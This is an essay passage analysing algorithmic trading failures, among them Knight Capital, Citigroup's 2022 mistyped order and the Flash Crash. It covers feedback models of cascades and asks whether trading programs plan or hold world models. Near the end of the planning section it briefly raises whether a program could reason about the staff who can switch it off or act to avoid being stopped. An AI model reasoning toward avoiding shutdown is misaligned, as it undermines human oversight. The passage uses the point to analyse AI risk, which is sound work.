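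Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million on the prices it offered based on that data. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### One faulty program

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls malfunctions *component failure accidents* and interaction failures *system accidents*. Her examples of system accidents include the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose components all operated as their designers had planned.

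Knight's loss was caused by a malfunction. Its router would have bought too many shares on any day when others were willing to sell, and a working counter would have prevented the loss. By contrast, Waddell & Reed's sell program in the Flash Crash would probably have finished its order without incident on a quieter day, and the official account identifies no bug whose repair would have prevented that crash.

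Other traders may have made Knight's loss worse. Fortune's Stephen Gandel wrote the next day that their computers had detected the burst of activity and joined in. He was writing before the cause was known, and the SEC's order doesn't confirm his account. Even if he was right, Knight's router sent the excess orders because of a defect in it, not because of anything other traders did.

The classification depends on what counts as one component. Peter Ladkin pointed out in a 1999 report on failures in aircraft and other complex systems that dividing a system differently can turn an interaction failure into a component failure, or the reverse. The natural unit for comparison with 2010 is a whole trading program, and by that division Knight had a component failure, because SMARS did not do what Knight had built it to do. Someone who treated each section of Knight's software as a separate component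 could say that the failure lay in the connections between them, because the new and old code used the same flag for different purposes and one section lacked information it needed from another.

Knight could have found its fault by examining only its own systems. It could have retested Power Peg in 2005, checked all eight servers in 2012, or compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in and noticed that a few hundred had become millions. A firm could do all of this perfectly and still contribute to a crash like the one in 2010, because tests of its own software would not show how other firms' programs would respond.

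### Citigroup's mistyped order

A program can also do great damage by correctly carrying out a bad instruction. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of share index units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks. Two UK regulators fined Citigroup and published detailed accounts in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

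The trader checked the order, but the field that should have shown its total value read −58,000,000, because the data feed for the index price was not working and the software used a price of −1 instead. The trader expected to see 58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the warnings that could be overridden. One of these should have shown the order's total size, but because market data was missing, it showed that the total could not be found. Hard limits, which traders could not override, blocked $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation box correctly showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Further checks removed $7 billion, and $189 billion went to an execution algorithm.

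The algorithm performed as Citigroup expected, according to the FCA. It was a common type that spreads an order over the day based on the usual trading volume at each hour. That made it safer in one respect than Waddell & Reed's algorithm, because a schedule set by past volume does not speed up when current volume jumps. Citigroup's controls also suspended 242 of the 284 stock orders while they were being carried out. In just under 14 minutes the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received. Citigroup lost $48 million.

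An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of Citigroup's first sales. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the fall, but Banking Dive reported that the German regulator BaFin said Citigroup's failures had led to a flash crash. The timing makes that plausible, though neither UK notice separates the effect of Citigroup's sales from that of other traders' reactions.

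As at Knight, the monitoring staff were little help. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. They were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't at first connect it with their own firm. The trader noticed a large and growing position that should not have been there, found the mistake, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30. A second team did not send an e-mail until 9:31.

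The Prudential Regulation Authority calls the typing mistake the immediate cause, but it also blames Citigroup's controls. Leveson argues that many accidents attributed to operators owe more to equipment design. She cites an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after a pilot entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot's chart identified Rozo as "R", but in the flight computer "R" stood for a different beacon, and the plane turned towards mountains. Citigroup's screen was similarly unhelpful, because its value field showed a reassuring number when a price was missing.

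Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a better safeguard, a limit on the total value of an order that traders could not override. In May 2022 that limit was $4 billion, which would have blocked the entire $444 billion order. The London desk had no such limit until 11 days after the error.

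## How do simple reactive rules combine into a crash?

Programs that all work as designed, unlike Knight Capital's, can produce a crash because the actions of some become the inputs of others. When a program sells in response to a falling price, it pushes the price down further, which can trigger more sales by other programs with similar rules.

### When one fall causes another

Suppose the price of a futures contract falls by 1 point, and this triggers sales that lower it by a further g points. Those g points trigger more sales, which lower it by another g × g points, and so on:

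total fall = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), for g below 1

The number g is the *feedback gain*, the size of the further fall that each one-point fall sets off. If g is 0.5, an initial fall of 1 point leads to further falls of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2 points. If g is 0.9, the same initial fall leads to a total of 10 points. Once g reaches 1, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the total has no limit in the model. In a real market, the fall eventually stops because buyers arrive or the sellers run out of things to sell.

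Small changes in the gain matter much more when it is already high. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total fall from 2 points to 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

The gain depends on how much traders sell for each point the price falls and how far their sales lower the price. Suppose that programs together sell 500 contracts for every point the price falls, and that selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by 1 point. The gain is then 0.5, so if someone sells 1,000 contracts for an unrelated reason, the price falls by 2 points in total.

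Now suppose that many buyers leave, and selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by 1.8 points at first. The programs still sell 500 contracts per point, but the gain is now 0.9, so the price eventually falls by 18 points. That fall is nine times as large as before the buyers left, although nobody has changed a rule. This would fit Kirilenko and colleagues' finding that high-frequency traders kept to much the same pattern during the Flash Crash.

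### When trading causes more trading

The large sell program of 2010 responded to volume, which can feed on itself in a similar way. As an illustration, suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever happens, and that the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. Each contract it sells then changes hands h more times within the minute, as short-term traders pass it on. So:

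volume this minute = 10,000 + 0.09 × (1 + h) × volume last minute

If volume settles, it settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.09(1 + h)). The table shows the results for different values of h, with volume starting at 10,000 a minute and an order to sell 75,000 contracts.

| Resales per contract (h) | Steady volume per minute | Program's steady sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
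| 5 | 21,739 | 1,957 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 13 minutes |
| 11 | None | None | 11 minutes |

The program barely affects volume if the contracts it sells are not resold, but with five resales per contract it roughly doubles both the market's volume and its own rate of selling. Above about 10.1 resales per contract, each contract traded leads to more than one being traded in the next minute, so volume has no steady level.

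That threshold makes little practical difference to an order of this size. With h = 10, the program finishes long before volume gets near a million, and with h = 11 it finishes only about two minutes sooner. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) makes the general point for a related family of models, where activity above the threshold grows exponentially but remains finite over any finite period.

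In this model, h would have to be about 8 to produce a steady volume of 50,000 contracts a minute, roughly the E-mini's rate just before its low on 6 May. The true value of h was probably lower, since other people were also trading more than usual. The model also leaves out prices. Faster selling would affect them through the first loop, by using up buy orders so that each further sale lowers the price more.

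### Loans and risk limits

Traders may also have to sell because they have borrowed money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2008), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, model speculators who borrow part of the price of what they buy. The rest, called the *margin*, has to come from their own capital. This creates two *liquidity spirals*:

- In a *loss spiral*, a falling price reduces the speculators' capital, so they have to sell some of their holdings, and the price falls further.
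- In a *margin spiral*, a falling price leads lenders to expect larger price swings, so they demand higher margins. Speculators who cannot pay have to sell. In October 1987, the margin on one futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen write the total effect as an infinite series with one term for each trip around the loop, much like the series for 1/(1 − g). They also show that the two spirals together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The simple price model gives the same result. A loss spiral with a gain of 0.4 turns a 1-point fall into 1.67 points, adding 0.67, and a margin spiral with the same gain adds the same amount. If both operate at once, the gain is 0.8 and the total fall is 5 points, so together they add 4 points, three times the sum of their separate effects.

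Their model can also have two stable prices for the same security. In one example, a security worth 120 trades either at 120, where speculators buy freely, or at about 94, where margins are too high for them to buy enough to raise the price. If the speculators lose 150, only a low price is stable. At some point, therefore, a tiny further loss of capital makes the price drop abruptly.

The speculators in this model maximise expected profit, foresee that they might run short of capital, and keep a safety buffer, but the spirals can still occur. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998 even though it had estimated that a severe crisis would raise the margin on top-rated commercial mortgages from 2% to 10%, and had negotiated loans with margins fixed for several weeks. Foresight by lenders can steady the market, though. In the model, lenders who know that a price fall is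 temporary can reduce margins because they expect a recovery.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin use the term *endogenous risk* for danger that people in a market create by reacting to one another, as opposed to danger from outside events such as a war. Shared risk limits are a common source. Many firms limit their *value-at-risk*, an estimate of the loss they are unlikely to exceed over a period such as a day. Suppose a firm calculates this as the value of its shares times twice their daily volatility, and sets a limit of $20,000. With volatility at 1%, it can hold $1 million of shares. If volatility rises to 2%, it must sell half of them.

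Selling when volatility rises is a sensible precaution for one small firm. But if many large firms follow the same rule, their sales push prices down and raise volatility, so the rule requires them to sell again. Each firm's estimate leaves out the volatility that the firms' own selling will create.

Lenders usually take hours or days to raise margins, which is too slow to explain the worst minutes of the Flash Crash. But the high-frequency traders' limits on their own holdings may have had a similar effect by making them sell into a falling market.

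### Measuring how much trading triggers itself

Researchers have tried to measure feedback in real markets with *self-exciting models*, or Hawkes processes, which were used early on to study earthquakes and aftershocks. In these models, some events come from outside, and every event makes further events more likely for a while. The *branching ratio*, n, is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. If n is below 1, one outside event triggers, directly or indirectly, an average of n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n) others, which is 3 if n is 0.75 and 19 if n is 0.95. If n and the rate of outside events also stay constant, n is the share of all events that earlier events triggered. The volume model above has the same form, with 0.09(1 + h) in place of n.

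Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied a model of this kind to more than 24 million changes in the E-mini's mid-price, which is halfway between the best buying and selling prices. Their estimate of n was about 0.3 in the late 1990s and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. On 6 May 2010 it rose to 0.95 at 2:45, from an average of 0.72. It was already unusually high at 2:30, two minutes before the large sell program started.

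Filimonov and Sornette compared the May crash with the fall on 27 April 2010, when Standard & Poor's downgraded Greek and Portuguese government debt. Prices fell and volume rose by similar amounts on the two days, but n did not change significantly in April. They concluded that outside news caused the April fall and that feedback within the market played a large part in the May crash.

The branching ratio counts price changes in both directions and ignores their size, so it differs from the feedback gain in the price model. Prices that keep moving up and down could produce a high ratio without a crash. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) reports a ratio of about 0.95 for orders in an electricity market, in both normal and stressed conditions.

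Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) soon disputed the estimates for the E-mini in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*. They allowed the influence of each event to fade much more slowly and analysed two months of data at a time, where Filimonov and Sornette had used windows of 10 to 30 minutes. They found n close to 1 throughout 1998–2011, with no upward trend. They then created artificial data in which n was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years. When they applied a method like Filimonov and Sornette's to these data, n wrongly appeared to be below 1 and rising. On this view, the total amount of feedback had not changed, but more of it was happening within half an hour. They reserved judgement on the result for the Flash Crash.

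Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that estimates of n near 1 could be far too high. If outside events come quickly for a while and then slowly, they form clusters, and a model with a steady outside rate will count those clusters as feedback. They showed that data with no feedback could give an estimate close to 1. Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020) controlled for such changes in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates* and found that n was usually far from 1.

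Faulty records can also look like feedback. Hyoeun Lee studied eight heavily traded US stocks in *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026). In such stocks, about half of the recorded changes in the best prices were brief by-products of how trades and quote updates from different exchanges reach the combined data feed. One price move often appeared as two, less than a millisecond apart. Leaving in these extra events roughly tripled the model's estimate of triggering within one second. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this particular error should not affect the 2010 estimates.

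An estimate below 1 doesn't rule out a short period above it. In simulations by Sornette, n was 1.35 for a brief episode and 0.65 the rest of the time, and the standard method typically gave 0.96. The estimate of 0.95 for 6 May could have arisen in a similar way. Such episodes would matter because, according to *Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (2019), a simple self-exciting model can account for occasional crises only if the market is always very close to the threshold or if the strength of the feedback varies and sometimes crosses it. Varying feedback would fit the price model, where the gain rises when buyers leave. The paper also proposes a nonlinear model that produces occasional crises without either condition.

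Relying on any particular value of n would be unwise. The contrast between the two days in 2010 is better evidence because the same method produced both results, but even that contrast could be partly an artefact if outside orders suddenly began arriving faster on 6 May.

### Why similar responses matter

The danger from reactive programs depends on how their responses add up. Suppose ten programs each sell when the price falls, and each has a gain of 0.09. One alone would turn a 1-point fall into a fall of 1.1 points, and the firm that owned it might reasonably consider it harmless. All ten together have a gain of 0.9 and would turn the same fall into one of 10 points. If five of them instead bought as much as the other five sold when the price fell, their effects would cancel out and the fall would remain 1 point.

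In *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?* (2011), Lee, Cheng and Koh simulated a market of simple programs. It had three stocks, each trading on two exchanges, and an index based on them. The programs included market makers, 18 traders that placed random orders, 27 that followed trends, and nine arbitrageurs that traded when index and stock prices diverged. Three other programs sold heavily once a stock fell below 60% of its starting price. Four more began selling when the main exchange slowed trading, as some people might if they took the slowdown as a bad sign.

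When the exchanges slowed down at different times, prices collapsed, in some cases to the market makers' stub quotes of $1. When the two slowdowns came closer together, the market had no time to recover from the first shock before the second, and prices remained unstable for longer. Lee, Cheng and Koh mainly blamed strategies that responded to the same market variables in similar ways, and exchanges that changed the rules during trading. In an earlier study, they found that their simulated market broke down once somewhere between 60% and 80% of the traders followed systematic strategies.

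The simulation shows that simple rules are enough to produce a cascade, but it is a poor guide to how large a real one would be. In the main scenario, the index's lowest value was 87% below its highest, whereas the real E-mini's range between 2:30 and 3:00 on 6 May was only about 7%. The researchers also built in some of the result by including programs that would sell as soon as trading slowed.

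Programs may behave alike because they learn from the same data, even if nobody has given them the same rule. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a market in which some investors use AI predictions that share a common error. If the error makes the predictions too pessimistic, these investors all sell together. The lower price then damages the real value of the asset, for example by making it harder for a company to borrow, and later predictions become more pessimistic still. The strength of this loop is

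r = φ × ρ × β / λ′

where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals, β is how strongly prices affect real values, and λ′ is how far an order moves the price. Extreme losses are 1/(1 − r) times as large as they would be without AI. If either ρ or β is zero, so is r, and the AI investors don't amplify losses at all.

Meng and Chen estimate that φ is about 0.7, ρ about 0.6 and β about 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. These estimates are rough because they come partly from investment managers' quarterly holdings reports, which cannot show how programs react within minutes. The estimate of β is also based on how long prices stay away from estimated values rather than on a direct test of cause and effect.

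The model also implies that r grows more than proportionally with AI adoption, because λ′ falls as adoption rises. This step is puzzling, because a lower λ′ means orders move prices less, which would normally make a market safer and, in the simple price model, would lower the gain. The more basic conclusion, that similar signals make feedback stronger, doesn't depend on this step. Meng and Chen acknowledge that any model with feedback can produce a multiplier of the form 1/(1 − r), so the formula alone cannot show that AI is the cause.

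### What speed adds, and why foresight is not required

The speed of each round determines whether people have time to interrupt the process, although it does not appear in the formula 1/(1 − g). With a gain of 0.9, the price completes nine-tenths of its total fall in 22 rounds, counting the first fall. If each round takes a minute, people have more than 20 minutes to find out what is happening and decide whether to buy or stop trading, but if each round takes a second, they have 22 seconds. At the peak of the Flash Crash, the E-mini's mid-price changed 194 times in one second.

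Speed matters here because it leaves people less time to intervene, not because it lets one trader act before another. In one version of their simulation, Lee and colleagues replaced continuous trading with auctions at set intervals, so that no program could gain by acting first. This made no obvious difference to the market's stability. Crashes can also be slow. The liquidity spirals of 1987 and 1998 took days or longer, which gave people more opportunity to respond before the damage was complete.

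The mechanism therefore needs *coupling*, meaning that one trader's actions change what others respond to, and it needs enough traders to respond in the same direction. When it also runs faster than people can react, it can produce a flash crash. None of the programs needs to look ahead. The gain depends on how much traders sell when the price falls, not on why they sell. A stop-loss order, a lender's demand and a careful forecast can all lead to the same sale.

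Planning can even raise the gain. A planner that expects other people's selling to lower the price may sell everything at once, as the one with 200 shares did, and many planners with the same forecast would help cause the fall they expected. Planning can also lower the gain, if a program predicts a recovery and buys, but a purely reactive rule that buys whenever prices fall can do the same. A crash is therefore weak evidence about whether the programs involved were planning.

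## Did the trading algorithms really have no plans or world models?

Waddell & Reed's 9% rule, stop-loss orders and Knight Capital's Power Peg almost certainly had no plans and no model of what their orders would do to the market. But other trading programs follow rules that researchers derived from such a model, and some calculate a whole schedule of trades before making the first one. How the high-frequency programs of 2010 chose their orders is largely unknown outside the firms that ran them.

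### Programs with no model

Carlsmith's definition requires both a model of how actions cause outcomes and the use of that model to select actions. A program with no such model meets neither requirement.

As the CFTC and SEC staffs described it, the 9% rule included no estimate of the price its contracts would sell for, or of how its own sales would add to the volume it was measuring. By Carlsmith's predictive standard, the program wasn't planning to get a good price either. An observer who thought it was would have expected it to slow down as buy orders ran out, but it sped up.

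The observer could keep the theory by deciding that the program's objective was to make up 9% of trading, but by that standard a thermostat plans to keep a room at 20 degrees, and Carlsmith says thermostats don't plan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, points out that people can fit beliefs and objectives even to a policy that picks actions at random. The predictive standard is useful only if the observer chooses an objective first and then finds that the system pursues it in new circumstances.

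The 9% rule set the pace of Waddell & Reed's selling without using a forecast, but another part of the program may have used one. Half of the orders were limit orders, so some part of the program had to choose prices for them.

A stop-loss order is simpler. Its owner may have planned, by imagining a fall and deciding in advance how to respond, but the order only compares the price with a trigger. Once triggered, it will sell a $40 share for one cent if that is the best price any buyer is offering, which a planner trying to limit a loss would not normally do when the price might recover within minutes.

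Power Peg had a memory while its counter worked, but by 2012 it no longer had a working counter. The counter had only recorded the current state. Richens and colleagues distinguish such a record from a predictive world model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action.

The good regulator theorem could give such a program a model only in a sense too broad to be useful here. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy must be deterministic. Under the theorem, this policy counts as the model, even if it prescribes the same action in every state. Power Peg without its counter was close to such a policy, because its next step was always to send another order.

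### A selling schedule from a model of the market

Execution algorithms can be much more sophisticated than the 9% rule. Selling a large holding all at once gets a predictable but poor price. Selling it slowly gets a better price on average, but the market may move in the meantime. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, worked out the best compromise.

In their model, selling lowers the price in two ways. *Temporary impact* affects only the units sold in the current interval and has worn off by the next, like the 5-cent effect in the example with 200 shares. *Permanent impact* also lowers the price of everything sold later. On top of this, the price moves randomly for reasons unrelated to the sale. The cost of a schedule is the difference between what the holding was worth at the start and what the sales bring in. Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule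 that minimises

E + λV

where E is the expected cost, V is the variance of the cost, and λ is how strongly the seller dislikes uncertainty. If both kinds of impact are proportional to the speed of selling, the best schedule is

x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT)

Here X is the number of units at the start, x(t) is the number that should be left at time t, and T is the deadline. The hyperbolic sine, sinh(z), is (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. The urgency of the sale is κ, and for short trading intervals κ² is approximately λσ²/η, where σ is the volatility of the price and η is the strength of the temporary impact. Higher volatility therefore moves sales earlier, and higher temporary impact spreads them more evenly.

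The table shows how many shares the seller sells each hour under the schedule, starting with 1,000 shares and four hours to sell them. The first column is for a seller who doesn't mind uncertainty at all.

| Hour | λ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 250 | 413 | 633 |
| 2 | 250 | 263 | 234 |
| 3 | 250 | 180 | 90 |
| 4 | 250 | 144 | 43 |

This method meets both parts of Carlsmith's definition. The model represents how sales cause costs, and the calculation uses it to choose the best of all possible schedules. Almgren and Chriss describe a schedule as a "plan concerning how to trade a block of securities".

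But the program that carries out the schedule doesn't need to look ahead. Almgren and Chriss prove that recalculating partway through would not change the schedule. With κ = 0.5, for example, 587 shares are left after one hour. Solving the problem again for 587 shares and three hours gives 324 shares left an hour later, the same as in the original schedule. Recalculating changes nothing because past price moves in the model contain no information about future ones.

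The result depends on the assumptions. If the seller knows that a company will announce its earnings at noon, the best approach is to follow one schedule until then and choose another based on the news. The morning's schedule will usually differ from the one for a day without an announcement, so the seller takes account of the event before it happens. An unexpected shock also calls for a new schedule, and Almgren and Chriss advise watching the market for such shocks. They mention work by three researchers at the brokerage ITG in which the seller gives more weight to a bad result than to an equally large good one. In that case the best strategy depends on how the sale has gone so far and on the current price.

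A seller who did recalculate during the Flash Crash would not necessarily have slowed down. If volatility (σ) doubled and temporary impact (η) became four times as strong, σ²/η would not change, and neither would the urgency of the sale.

### A market maker that follows a formula

Market makers have a different problem, because they can't choose when other people will trade with them. If they buy more than they sell, they end up with shares that may lose value. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, derived a rule for setting buying and selling prices that takes this risk into account. It starts from a reference price:

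r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

The symbols mean:

- s: the market's mid-price;
- q: the number of shares the market maker holds, which is negative if it has sold shares it doesn't own;
- γ: how strongly the market maker dislikes risk;
- σ: the volatility of the price;
- T − t: the time left in the trading period.

The market maker offers to buy somewhat below r and to sell the same distance above it. The gap between the two prices, called the *spread*, is

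γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) × ln(1 + γ/k)

where k measures how quickly the chance of a trade falls as the market maker's price gets further from the mid-price.

Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulations used a starting price of $100, with γ = 0.1, σ = 2, k = 1.5 and T = 1. Suppose a market maker holds two shares at the start. Its reference price is 100 − 2 × 0.1 × 4 × 1 = $99.20, and its spread is $1.69, so it offers to buy at about $98.35 and sell at about $100.05. Both prices are 80 cents lower than they would be if it held nothing. Other traders are therefore more likely to buy from it than to sell to it, which tends to bring its holding back towards zero. If its holding and the mid-price are the same halfway through the period, the reference price is $99.60, because less time is left for the shares to lose value.

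The formula is meant to reduce risk, and in 1,000 simulated runs its profits varied less than those of a strategy that ignored its holding and centred its prices on the mid-price. That strategy earned more on average.

Deriving the two formulas took a lot of looking ahead. Avellaneda and Stoikov used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the period to find the best prices for every earlier moment and every holding. Their model includes how the market maker's own prices affect how often others trade with it. They then simplified the solution to get the formulas. A program that uses them only inserts the current numbers, without simulating anything or comparing one pair of prices with another.

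### Is a rule made by planning itself a plan?

A program isn't a planner just because its designer planned. An engineer might use a detailed model of a building to choose a thermostat's settings, but the thermostat only compares the temperature with a number. Similarly, an analyst could work out the schedule of 413, 263, 180 and 144 shares and type it into a program. The program would then carry out a plan it hadn't made, and Carlsmith's definition requires a system to both make and carry out plans.

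A program that estimates volatility and impact for itself, calculates the schedule and then follows it does make and execute a plan. It may never reconsider the plan, but Carlsmith doesn't require planning to be continuous. His definition also sets no conditions on the algorithm, so the program can solve an equation instead of searching through schedules one by one. Either method selects the schedule with the best predicted result.

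The market maker's formula is harder to classify. Like a planner, it keeps its objective separate from its model. Raising γ makes the program more cautious, while raising σ represents a more volatile market, and in both cases its prices change much as a planner's would. Someone who knew the program's objective could therefore predict its behaviour in many situations without knowing the formula, which no one could do with the 9% rule.

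A program using the formula resembles a planner only while the model's assumptions hold. Avellaneda and Stoikov assume that the market maker has no opinion about which way the price will move. Suppose reliable news arrives that a $100 share will be worth $97 by the end of the period. A planner that could use the news would immediately lower its prices. The formula has no input for the news, so a program holding no shares would keep offering to buy at about $99.15 until the market price fell.

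Every planner has limits of this kind. AlphaGo can't use news either, but it can evaluate new Go positions by comparing what would follow from different moves. The formula covers a much smaller range of situations, and all the comparing happened before the program ran. Carlsmith treats resemblance to human planning as a matter of degree, so it seems most reasonable to call the formula a borderline case and a program that calculates its own selling schedule a narrow planner.

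### Predicting a price without comparing actions

High-frequency traders often took the last orders at a price just before it moved, which suggests that they could predict very short-term price changes. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues add that these traders then placed new orders at the next price. They also "scratched" more of their trades than market makers did, meaning they quickly bought and sold at the same price.

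A program could take the last orders with a simple rule, such as "if people are buying and fewer than 100 contracts are left at this price, buy them". It could also buy whenever a statistical forecast showed a rise. The forecast would be a model of the market, but it would predict only the price, not how the result of buying would differ from the result of waiting. The program would therefore fail part (b) and also part (a), which requires a model of what actions cause.

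Suppose instead that the program calculates the expected profit from each option. It estimates a 70% chance that the E-mini will rise by one step before it falls by one. At $12.50 a step, buying has an expected profit of 0.7 × $12.50 − 0.3 × $12.50 = $5, ignoring fees, and waiting has an expected profit of zero, so the program buys. It has compared predicted outcomes, though on a very small scale. As in the example with 200 shares, a fixed rule ("buy if the chance of a rise is above 50%") could make the same trades until conditions changed.

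We can't tell from the trading records which method the firms used. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading hardly changed on 6 May. This is some evidence for fixed rules, because a program with a good model of its own impact should have behaved differently once the order book was nearly empty, but a planner with a cruder model might not have. These traders also tended to return their holdings to a normal level, but either the market maker's formula or a simple limit on holdings would produce that behaviour.

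Kirilenko and colleagues say the CFTC shut off academic access to the relevant data after they published their first results, so further study is difficult.

### Does success require a world model?

One might still argue that a program could not trade successfully for years without a model of the market, and a theorem by Richens and colleagues seems to support this. The theorem applies to an agent that can pursue many different goals, some of which require several steps in order. It assumes that the agent's environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see the current one. It also assumes that fixed probabilities determine the next state after each action, and that every state can be reached from every other.

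Let n be the largest number of steps, or sub-goals, in the goals the agent can handle. Let δ be its maximum failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that an outsider who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate each of the probabilities that govern its surroundings, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

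where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and at most 0.075 for goals of up to 101 steps.

In the proof, the agent chooses between goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose it can aim for either at least k of its next 100 orders to trade or fewer than k. If a competent agent prefers the first goal when k is below 30 and the second when k is above 30, each order probably has about a 30% chance of trading. Since we can infer this fact about the market from the agent's choices, the agent must contain it in some form.

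Richens and colleagues also tried this in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

None of this applies to the 9% rule, a stop-loss order or Power Peg, because nobody can give them a new goal. Each does one thing, and doing one thing well can require very little knowledge. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on the immediate result of its next action, even though no one can infer anything about the probabilities from its choices. A program that profits from the next price change may be much closer to this case than to the general agent of the main theorem.

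The market maker's formula shows how little we can learn from a narrow program's behaviour. In the example, someone who knew the program's holding and the time left could work out from its reference price that γσ² = 0.4. But the risk aversion could be 0.1 with a volatility of 2, or 0.4 with a volatility of 1. The spread would not show which, because it also depends on k, which is unknown too. A program with high risk aversion in a calm market can therefore behave exactly like one with low risk aversion in a volatile market.

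*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that can't see all of their surroundings. This makes the theorem more relevant to markets, where traders can't see one another's intentions. The paper also shows that somewhat less general agents must contain a world model, though these agents still have to handle a variety of goals with several steps.

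The theorem also doesn't show that narrow programs lack world models, since a programmer can build one in, as with a selling schedule. A program that has a model doesn't necessarily plan. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it for planning.

### Which programs planned?

The table classifies the main programs by what they did while running.

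| Program | Did it plan? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed's 9% rule | No | The staffs' description, though how the program priced its limit orders is unknown |
| Stop-loss orders | No | The definition of the order |
| Power Peg | No | The SEC's account of the code |
| Sarao's spoofing program | Apparently not, but it carried out his plan | The CFTC's description |
| Citigroup's execution algorithm in 2022 | Probably not, but it followed a schedule made in advance | The FCA's description |
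| High-frequency and arbitrage programs in 2010 | Unknown | Trading records and interviews, but no public code |

No public evidence identifies a particular program in these crashes as a narrow planner, but it would be surprising if the market had none. By May 2010, Almgren and Chriss's method had been public for 11 years and Avellaneda and Stoikov's for two, and thousands of accounts were trading the E-mini. The evidence supports the claim that several programs with important roles in the crashes had no plans or world models, but it would be wrong to say the same of trading algorithms in general.

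Even the narrow planners would almost certainly have lacked strategic awareness. The models in this section represent prices, volatility, order flow and the effects of the program's own trades, but not the firm that owns the program, the staff who can switch it off, or what the program could do with more money or computing power. A program using one of these models could calculate that selling 413 shares in the first hour was better than selling 250, but not that it would sell more shares if nobody could stop it.

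## How much harm did such crashes do, and what ended them?

People often say that the Flash Crash wiped out $1 trillion, which makes Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million look trivial. But "loss" can mean at least three things:

- *a fall in market value*, where market value is the price of a share multiplied by the number of shares that exist;
- *a transfer*, which is money that one trader loses and another gains;
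- *lasting damage*, such as a ruined firm, or goods and services that nobody produces because of the crash.

### What the $1 trillion measured

The $1 trillion was a fall in market value. Suppose a company has a million shares priced at $40, and someone sells 100 of them at $38. The company's market value falls by $2 million, although only $3,800 has changed hands and the seller is $200 worse off. If the next trade is at $40, the market value returns to $40 million.

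Much the same happened to the whole US market on 6 May 2010. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told a Senate committee that the Dow was already down about 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and dropped another 5.49% in the next five minutes. A 7% fall in a market worth $14 trillion is enough to produce the often-quoted loss of about $1 trillion. The market had recovered most of the loss by soon after 3 p.m., and shareholders who didn't trade that afternoon ended up roughly where they would have been without the crash.

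The transfers were much smaller, because most shares did not change hands. According to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, people traded about $56 billion of shares during the chaos. CME Group counted 1.08 million E-minis traded between 2:30 and 3:00, worth nearly $60 billion. If every seller in both markets had received 5% too little, sellers would have lost about $6 billion to buyers. The real figure was probably lower. Some shares sold at far steeper discounts, but 5% is a high estimate for most of the trades. The total also includes contracts that short-term traders bought and resold at similarly low prices, losing little or nothing.

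The exchanges reversed some of the transfers by cancelling trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 prices. According to the SEC, this affected 286 securities. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold one for $17 did not.

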